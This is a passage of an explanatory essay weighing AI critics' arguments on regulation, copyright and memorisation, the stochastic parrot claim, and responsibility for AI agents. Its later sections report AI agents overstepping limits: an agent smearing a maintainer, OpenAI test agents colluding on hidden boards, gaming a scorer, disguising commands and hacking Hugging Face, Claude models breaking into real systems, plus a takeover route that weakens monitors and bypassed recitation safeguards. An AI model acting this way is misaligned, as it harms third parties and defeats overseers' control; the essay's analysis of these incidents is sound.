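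But the law doesn't oblige them to look. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* explains that laws of this type concern disasters such as the release of a weapon of mass destruction, or a single incident that kills more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that talks one teenager into suicide falls far below that threshold. Lawmakers have had to write separate bills to require audits for such cases. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Californian bills that would require independent audits of companion chatbots for child safety, and the New York Senate has passed a bill requiring audits for discrimination.

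Liability covers a wider range of harms, since a company that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to prevent small ones as well as large ones. It works less well as the harm grows, because victims can't collect more than the company owns, and human extinction would leave no victims alive to sue.

Some of the work on present harms that critics want for its own sake might also make a catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could worsen other threats to humanity. Fake news, for example, could stop people from co-operating in a deadly pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

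Critics can answer that budgets and legislative time are still finite. Legislators can save some time by addressing both kinds of harm in one bill, as Connecticut did in 2026 with a law that protects whistleblowers at frontier companies and regulates chatbots. But the two kinds of harm need different inspectors, because an expert on viruses is unlikely to know how to test hiring software for racial bias. A state that can afford ten inspectors has to decide how many of each to employ, which requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how much inspections would reduce the danger.

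## Plagiarism and the claim that AI only copies

An illustrator who calls an AI picture generator a plagiarist may mean that the company behind it used her pictures without asking, or that it gives customers near-copies without crediting her. Other critics mean that AI can only copy. Kagan-Kans's essay in Transformer quotes a New York Review of Books description of chatbots as plagiarists that "obscure and randomize their sources but do not transcend them".

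The word therefore covers three claims:

- *Taking*: companies trained their models on people's work without consent.
- *Reproduction*: the models output that work without credit.
- *Mere recombination*: the models can do nothing except rearrange it.

The claim that AI merely recombines existing text is the only one of these objections that concerns capability, because it implies a limit on what AI can do. Training on stolen work or copying without credit implies no such limit, just as a chef who learned from stolen recipe books or serves a rival's dish without credit may still cook well and invent new dishes. The recombination claim also matters most for AI risk. A system that could only rearrange old text could not find a security flaw that nobody had written about, so anyone who believed the claim would have a good reason to dismiss many of the warnings.

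### Court rulings on taking and reproduction

Courts decide whether AI companies broke copyright law, which is a narrower question than whether they did wrong. Someone who passes off a Shakespeare sonnet as their own commits plagiarism but doesn't infringe copyright. Selling pirated novels with the authors' names on the covers is copyright infringement, but it isn't plagiarism.

American companies usually rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, especially uses that turn it into something new. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites.

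Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, but Anthropic had won on the question of training. Under Alsup's ruling, it would have owed the authors little if it had bought the books.

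Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same summer. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither group of suing authors had compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Both decisions therefore left room for a later plaintiff with better evidence of reproduction.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to train a competing legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product found existing court opinions and didn't write anything. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content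 Fight* says the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases soon. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that the law on training was still unsettled on 5 November.

German judges have been harder on the companies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and those stored inside the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

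In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, on most points, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by an openly partisan journalists' union, lists four kinds of infringement: copying songs for training, storing them in the model, offering that model to the public and letting it output the songs again. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image model was not a copy of its training pictures.

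A writer may reasonably think that training on her books was wrong even if it was legal. But neither the rulings nor her complaint is evidence that AI is incapable. According to Claims Journal, copyright owners mainly argue that the companies use their work to generate competing content, which threatens their livelihoods. This argument gets stronger as the models improve, because writers lose sales only if the models write well enough to compete with them.

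### How much text a model stores

Researchers call it *memorisation* when a model stores training text closely enough to reproduce it, and *extraction* when they get the text back out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) observes that commercial training has made memorisation a legal question about copyright as well as a technical one.

The standard test for whether a model has memorised a text uses a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, about 37 words. A shorter match proves little, because many people write phrases such as "two cups on the table" without copying each other.

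Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a single attempt can miss text that the model has stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability that the model would produce the exact continuation. This is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn:

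P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each correct token in a 50-token continuation had a probability of 90%, the whole continuation would have a probability of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per correct token.

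They also tested models on books published after training had finished, to check that lucky guesses wouldn't meet this threshold. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close. In one 2025 novel, the most likely passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

They applied the test to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download, moving through each book about ten characters at a time. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time when given the preceding words.

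| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case against Meta, which makes the Llama models. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is far more famous, and the many copies and quotations of it online probably helped Llama memorise it. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages of the book, starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D".

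Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that both novels came from. Memorisation is therefore rare in Meta's model, even though the model contains J. K. Rowling's book. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model may legally be a derivative work of the few books it has memorised. They add that it is hard for all authors to sue together, because each book needs its own evidence.

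Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against recitation, so Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, neither of which refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

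These are the best results from several settings, and Llama was already known to have memorised the books. Even so, most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, so the figures don't show how much current models would recite.

Some larger figures in circulation are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reports that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training on other books. Cooper (2026) explains why that figure is unsound in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, asked it 100 times to write the excerpt in the author's style, and counted every match of five or more words anywhere in the book. This produces roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, so some of it would match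 by chance. Some matches could also come from the summary.

Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copying, in passages hundreds of words long, and thinks it plausible that extra training could reveal much more. He published his criticism because people planning lawsuits had asked him about the paper. He also warns that extracting a book's text from a model doesn't show that the output could replace the book in the market, a question that matters in copyright law. Few readers would bypass a chatbot's safeguards to avoid buying *Harry Potter*.

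The reproduction claim is therefore true of some books and some models. But all these tests measure what researchers can get a model to recite, and they don't show how much of its everyday output is recitation. A model that can recite a novel may still write a new letter to a landlord.

### The stochastic parrot argument

The best-known argument that language models only recombine existing text comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper is about other problems with large language models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from their training data. Its most famous passage describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, using information about how the pieces tend to combine but without any reference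 to meaning. On this account, readers find meaning in the result because they are used to text that someone wrote to mean something.

The argument for the part about meaning is in an earlier paper, which Bender wrote with the linguist Alexander Koller in 2020. It has four steps:

1. The meaning of a sentence is a relation between its words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them.
2. Speakers' intentions usually concern things outside language.
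3. A language model's training data contains only the words, which Bender and Koller call form.
4. The model therefore has no way to learn the relation.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus knows nothing about life on land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

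The four steps are compatible with any observable result, since even perfect answers would only be more form. But the octopus story suggests that a system trained on form alone will fail when it has to work out something new. The bear is a poor test of this for chatbots, since their training data includes plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller also offered a better test. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", found that it couldn't, and argued that this kind of problem was beyond any model trained purely on language.

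GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in the same year, was also trained only on text. It answered about 80% of three-digit additions correctly when shown a few examples. OpenAI searched the training data for the test problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 can't have copied most of its answers. Bender and Koller's prediction was wrong, although their account of meaning could still be right.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it was never about systems like today's. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its data connected words to something other than words. Many models now train on pictures as well as text, and developers also reward them for writing programs that run and getting sums right. If the argument therefore doesn't apply to these models, it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

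In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes machine learning as extracting patterns from training data and applying them to inputs outside that data, so she doesn't claim that AI only copies. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also distinguishes three kinds of generalisation: a system working on new examples of its task, one type of algorithm suiting many tasks, and a single system learning as flexibly as a person does. She mainly objects to research that pursues the third.

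She does make a capability claim when she says that the systems people call AI are all separate and purpose-built. That fairly describes programs that predict protein shapes or match photographs of faces. It fits language models badly, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a legal term.

*The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence*, a column in The Irish Times, treats the idea that AI is a stochastic parrot as a widely held belief. It argues that words such as "thinking" and "understanding" never had the precise meanings that sceptics now defend. If so, neither the sceptics' "it doesn't understand" nor the enthusiasts' "it does understand" is a safe basis for predicting what a system will do.

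### Results that no training text contained

"Recombination" can also be vague. If it includes any new arrangement of old words and ideas, then AI only recombines, but so did Darwin, and the claim sets no limit on what AI can do. To set a limit, the claim has to mean that AI can't produce correct answers that people haven't already written down. If AI solved a famous open problem, that would refute this version, because there was no existing solution to copy.

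On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication. This means multiplying grids of numbers, and it is one of the most common operations in computing. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width and height of the grids multiplies the work by eight, or two to the power of three. Mathematicians had spent decades bringing that exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2. The proof shows that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling the width and height of very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8.

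According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper proved that no method can do better. A model that only repeated what experts had written would have been more likely to give the exponent as 2.

Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) describes another result that OpenAI released on the same day. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in very high dimensions. The AI disproved it, and the disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects it if any step is false, however fluent the writing. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open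 problem in mathematics, was also resolved in November with the help of AI.

Sceptics are right to check whether an apparent discovery is a copy. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he hadn't known about. One person can easily miss an obscure solution, but it is very hard to believe that a whole field missed a proof about matrix multiplication when it had been looking for one for decades.

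The new proofs use known techniques that the AI learned from other people's work, but human mathematicians also use techniques they learned from others. Even if the AI tried a huge number of combinations and discarded those that failed, it still found a correct result that nobody had before.

These results refute the general claim that AI only recombines existing work, but they don't show that AI is original at everything. A proof checker can verify whether a system's proof is correct. No comparable check exists for novels, so a critic can accept the proofs and still find AI's prose derivative. The Irish Times describes how Yascha Mounk spent a morning getting Claude to write a political theory paper that he thought a serious journal could publish after minor revisions. The paper wasn't very original, and Mounk's point was that most academic papers aren't either.

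A model that memorises a lot can still produce new results. Cooper and colleagues found that larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, and that newer Llama models memorise more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Larger and newer models are usually better at solving problems too. If models memorised instead of learning to solve problems, those that memorised the most should be the worst at new problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, and programmers were using it at the time to write software to their own specifications.

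### Models trained on openly licensed text

If the only problem with AI were that it takes people's work, a model trained only on freely offered text would solve it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built such a model in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) to see how good it would be. They collected about eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or that its owners had licensed for anyone to use, change and share. Their 30 sources included government documents, old books, research papers and computer code. They left out several collections because they couldn't be confident that the real owners had granted the licences.

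They then trained two models called Comma, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Each has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The first model did better than models of the same size and training budget, including Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming and worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because personal blogs and hobby websites are seldom openly licensed. The second model was competitive with Llama 2 7B.

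Both are weak by current standards. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and by 2025 Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size, already did better than Comma on most tests. Qwen3 had much more training, on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the licences.

To separate the two, Kandpal and colleagues trained small, otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text from different collections. A collection of web pages gathered without regard to licences gave the best results on most tests, but Comma's text gave the best results on scientific and scholarly knowledge. Asking permission therefore seems to reduce performance somewhat, but much less than the gap between Comma and today's best models might suggest.

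Nobody has yet built a model from openly licensed text alone that competes with the best ones, so a critic can fairly say that the industry's success depends on taking writers' work. Ahmed and colleagues note that companies accused of infringement argue that they need copyrighted material to produce competitive models. But if the models are so good because of writers' work, that is a reason to pay the writers rather than to doubt that the models work.

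Most of the objection about taking doesn't apply to Comma, but an open licence isn't quite the same as consent to AI training, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer who shared her code in 2012 agreed to terms that allow such training, but she may never have imagined it and may object now.

Open licensing barely answers the objection about reproduction, because a company could have permission to use all its training text and still sell a model that plagiarises. Comma could memorise its training text like any other model, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The larger version was trained on some sources as many as 16 times. Many open licences require anyone who reuses the work to credit its author, but researchers are still looking for a reliable way to trace a model's output to the documents that influenced it.

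The claim that a language model only recombines its training text is as plausible for Comma as it is for Llama, because both learned by predicting the next token. A critic who called Llama a copying machine but made an exception for Comma would be judging how their training data was licensed.

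## Responsibility for what AI agents do

When an AI agent damages a stranger's property, people disagree about whether to discuss the agent or the company that ran it. In a September 2026 WIRED interview, quoted by Moskovitz (2026) on Mastodon, a critic of the industry asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" The critic said that after a bridge falls down, people ask who built it "to be so flimsy", and nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient.

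Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, made a similar argument in October. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complained that technology executives talk about superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and want to avoid liability under existing laws. She gave more detail in an interview with The Paper, a Chinese news site, published as *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said that OpenAI had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, and that the models did what they had been trained to do. She thinks the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI lacked basic safety practices, and that stories about a powerful AI escaping help the company avoid blame for this.

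The bridge comparison joins three questions:

- *Responsibility*: who must answer for the harm?
- *Cause*: what brought the act about?
- *Evidence*: what does the act show about the system's abilities and tendencies?

A company can be to blame for what its AI system did even if no one told the system to do it. The lack of an instruction is part of explaining what caused the action, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Suppose a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger mauls a visitor. The zoo is to blame, although nobody told the tiger to attack. The keepers still need to know whether this tiger attacks everyone it meets, because that affects how they should house it.

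Evidence that an AI agent tends to break rules can even strengthen the case against the company that runs it. Under the traditional common-law rule on dog bites, owners who knew their dog was dangerous are liable however careful they were, so a victim who sues under this rule needs evidence about the dog. Similarly, a company that knows its agents tend to break rules has less excuse for running them where they can reach other people's computers.

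### Where the bridge comparison holds

The comparison between AI agents and bridges is right about responsibility, because neither can pay damages or lose a licence. Engineers have never been able to excuse a bridge collapse on the grounds that they gave no instruction that caused it, and the same applies to the people who build an AI agent that causes harm without being told to.

The bridge analogy is less helpful about evidence. Engineers don't think a bridge decides to collapse, but they still have to study it to find out why it did. In November 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Knowing who had approved the slender design didn't explain the twisting. Engineers had to work out how the wind and the deck had acted on each other, and they now test models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

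The comparison between an AI agent and a bridge fails where the agent responds to obstacles. An agent that finds one route blocked may try another, whereas the wind doesn't shift to a weaker girder when engineers strengthen one. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, while a bridge carries its load the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A company that repairs the flaw its agents used therefore can't assume that it has solved the problem.

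An agent can decide something without being conscious. "Decide" can simply mean comparing several options and taking one, as a chess program does. In that sense an agent can decide to attack a company, whereas a bridge can't decide to fall, but the builder is still responsible in both cases.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, free software that scientists use to draw graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the proposal because the project required a human who understood each change. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog.

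The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator said that the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh or checked the post before it appeared. But the operator had supervised it very little. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator wasn't sure where some of the lines had come from.

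The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, because letting a combative agent loose on volunteers without watching it is negligent, even if nobody ordered the attack. This was difficult in practice because Shambaugh didn't know who the operator was. Telling an agent not to stand down makes a nasty blog post more likely, even if the instruction doesn't mention one, much as telling salespeople never to take no for an answer makes harassment more likely.

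The episode is weak evidence about the agent's tendencies, because outsiders couldn't check the operator's story. An operator who had ordered the attack would have had a motive to say the agent thought of it. If the story is true, it shows that an agent with a belligerent personality and little supervision can attack someone's reputation after a refusal, but not that an ordinary assistant would.

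The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. It retracted the article within days, and its editor apologised. The reporter said he had tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool, turned to ChatGPT when that failed, and ended up with paraphrases that he didn't check against the original. He and the site both took responsibility. Journalism already has a rule that whoever publishes a quotation is responsible for it, so nobody had to decide whether ChatGPT was a moral agent. Editors still need to know how often chatbots invent quotations, which is a separate question from who is to blame.

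### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the containment failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

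OpenAI is responsible for the attack on Hugging Face because it launched the agents and deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It also had some warning. Its own researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In early July the company paused some tests after agents broke into one of its internal systems, but it allowed testing to restart on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Gebru's charge of poor safety practice is therefore strong, especially given the models' earlier behaviour.

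The outside investigation wasn't designed to settle that charge. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them not to assess how effective its safeguards were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company released its own 37-page account on the same day. Wijk and colleagues didn't see it beforehand or check its claims.

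No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but other agents told some of them to. Each agent was instructed to break into a particular program using one specified flaw, and was told that any other method would fail. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by that method, which nobody had intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other. They then received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations. Neither OpenAI's training nor the agents' own initiative fully explains the attack.

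An early account, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, assumed that the AI was looking for an answer key. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. They believed, wrongly, that the test's automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and most of them hoped that Hugging Face would hold clues about the scorer. (It made no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.)

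The investigators studied motives by having an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
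| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the limits they were breaking. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered reporting the hacking or cheating, and none that tried to alert a human.

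This is good evidence that these models tended to continue after recognising that an action was off limits, but it is narrower than the number of agents suggests. About 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased research model, so their behaviour is more like one model's repeated response to a strange situation than a survey of AI systems. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The investigators had only six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol itself to read most of the records. They caught it making mistakes and expected that there were others.

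Gebru doubts that METR is independent. She told The Paper that its funders include people from the effective altruism movement, such as Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment in Anthropic. She also said its staff share a social circle with the people they assess. She would prefer experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' practices. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They add that some editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

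These are good reasons for caution, though they don't all favour the same conclusion. Someone who already expects AI to escape human control may read too much into the agents' messages, while someone who wants another invitation from OpenAI may be too lenient. Neither bias would cast doubt on the attack itself, which OpenAI and Hugging Face have both described. The security audit Gebru proposes would fill a gap, because METR studied the agents and somebody else needs to study the company. However, it couldn't replace METR's work, since it might show how the agents got out but not why they attacked anyone.

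### Cotra and Kaplan

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra gave her personal view that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She was comparing it with cases six months earlier, when single agents had edited tests or looked up answers, not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover. She was struck by the scale of the co-operation, and by agents that gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command.

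Cotra describes a route to an AI takeover with roughly four steps. Agents establish a hidden operation inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden agents control how it develops future models. Governments and armies that have come to depend on those models then lose control too. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, and she calls the other steps plausible.

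The incident supports the first step much more than the others. If each step had, say, a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Cotra says the agents were hardly trying to hide from humans; they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Her claim that they could easily have turned the same methods on human investigators is an extrapolation.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, is much more sceptical. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He may well be right, but Cotra's argument doesn't depend on that scenario, because her agents begin by trying to get a good mark. Kaplan also compares chatbots to a dog that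 can bark but can't bite, but he says agents are another matter, and he names cybersecurity and product liability among the things that should worry people. He and Cotra disagree greatly about where this could lead, but he doesn't deny that agents can do damage.

One of Cotra's readers raised a more specific doubt about whether "rogue agency" is the right description. Perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do that. This doesn't explain well why some agents sacrificed their own results if each cared only about its own task, but it fits better if training had taught them to co-operate on tasks. The simpler explanation isn't especially reassuring, because a system that can complete ordinary tasks better by hiding information may hide it without anything like a wish to rebel.

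### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic had similar trouble the same summer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company later found a fourth case. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a test environment run by another company was misconfigured, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

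Anthropic's models had an excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Causing harm because of that belief doesn't show that a model is dangerous, though carrying on despite clear signs that the belief is wrong does reveal something about the model. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company found no attempt at concealment.

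The assessment separates blame from the models' tendencies. The faulty configuration let the models reach real computers, but their reasoning explains what they did there. Paganini (2026) draws the same distinction in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, which traces all four break-ins to the configuration but also criticises the models' reasoning. Neither finding clears Anthropic, which built the models and chose to run the tests.

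Another case suggests that the configuration wasn't the whole problem. In its own test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by mistake, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September assessment contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July. If so, the later account is less convenient for the company, which makes it somewhat more believable. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, interview its staff and read records from outside the period of the incidents. Those terms are wider than the ones OpenAI set.

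### The responsibility gap

People asked who would be responsible for software agents long before those agents were a serious concern. Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* quotes a 1995 interview in which Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that people would "question who is responsible for the actions of an agent". One of her examples was an agent that bought something its user didn't want.

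The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 paper, "The responsibility gap". It is usually fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could have known what it would do and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or prevent. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the resulting harms. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the weapon. He took this as a reason not to use the weapons, so the responsibility gap began as an argument against deploying machines rather than an excuse for the people who deploy them.

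The gap is narrower than it first appears, because blame is only one kind of responsibility. The law can make someone pay for harm without proof that they were at fault, as it often does with people who keep tigers. Even when nobody deserves punishment for an accident, a company can owe the public an explanation or have a duty to prevent another. The European Union's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. AIhub regrets that the EU withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

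Each published incident also makes the next one easier to predict and so harder to excuse. In May 2026 OpenAI might have argued that it couldn't have foreseen secret message boards. By July its own researchers had seen them, and any company that runs a similar test can now read the METR report.

In practice there are often too many candidates for blame. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, told Fortune (2026) that companies are playing a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each point to another. She calls this accountability laundering. Gebru thinks several of them can be responsible at once. The Paper asked her about reports that an American military patrol had nearly boarded a merchant ship because an AI system wrongly identified it as carrying nuclear material. She would hold the company responsible if it had promoted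 an unreliable product for this use, and the users if they had acted on unverified intelligence.

### Lively verbs and bland ones

Phrases such as "went rogue" can obscure a company's responsibility for its AI. They imply that the AI betrayed the company, which makes the company sound like a victim. Gebru imagines a chatbot saying something dangerous to a child and the company blaming the chatbot. AIhub makes the related point that describing a system's ability to work unsupervised as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

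Some evidence suggests that wording affects how people assign responsibility. Epstein, Levine and colleagues, in "Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?" (2020), found that describing an AI as an agent or as a tool changed how participants divided credit for a picture among the people involved. Credit for a picture differs from blame for a break-in, but companies that want to avoid lawsuits still have a reason to care which description becomes common.

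Bland words can also excuse a company. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face called the attack a "security incident", a term that also covers minor problems such as a lost laptop. Futrelle reports that after researchers accused OpenAI's agents of uploading some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, the company insisted that the agents' actions had been "benign". Someone who wants to hold OpenAI to account should want to know whether the agents tried to steal passwords, as the researchers said.

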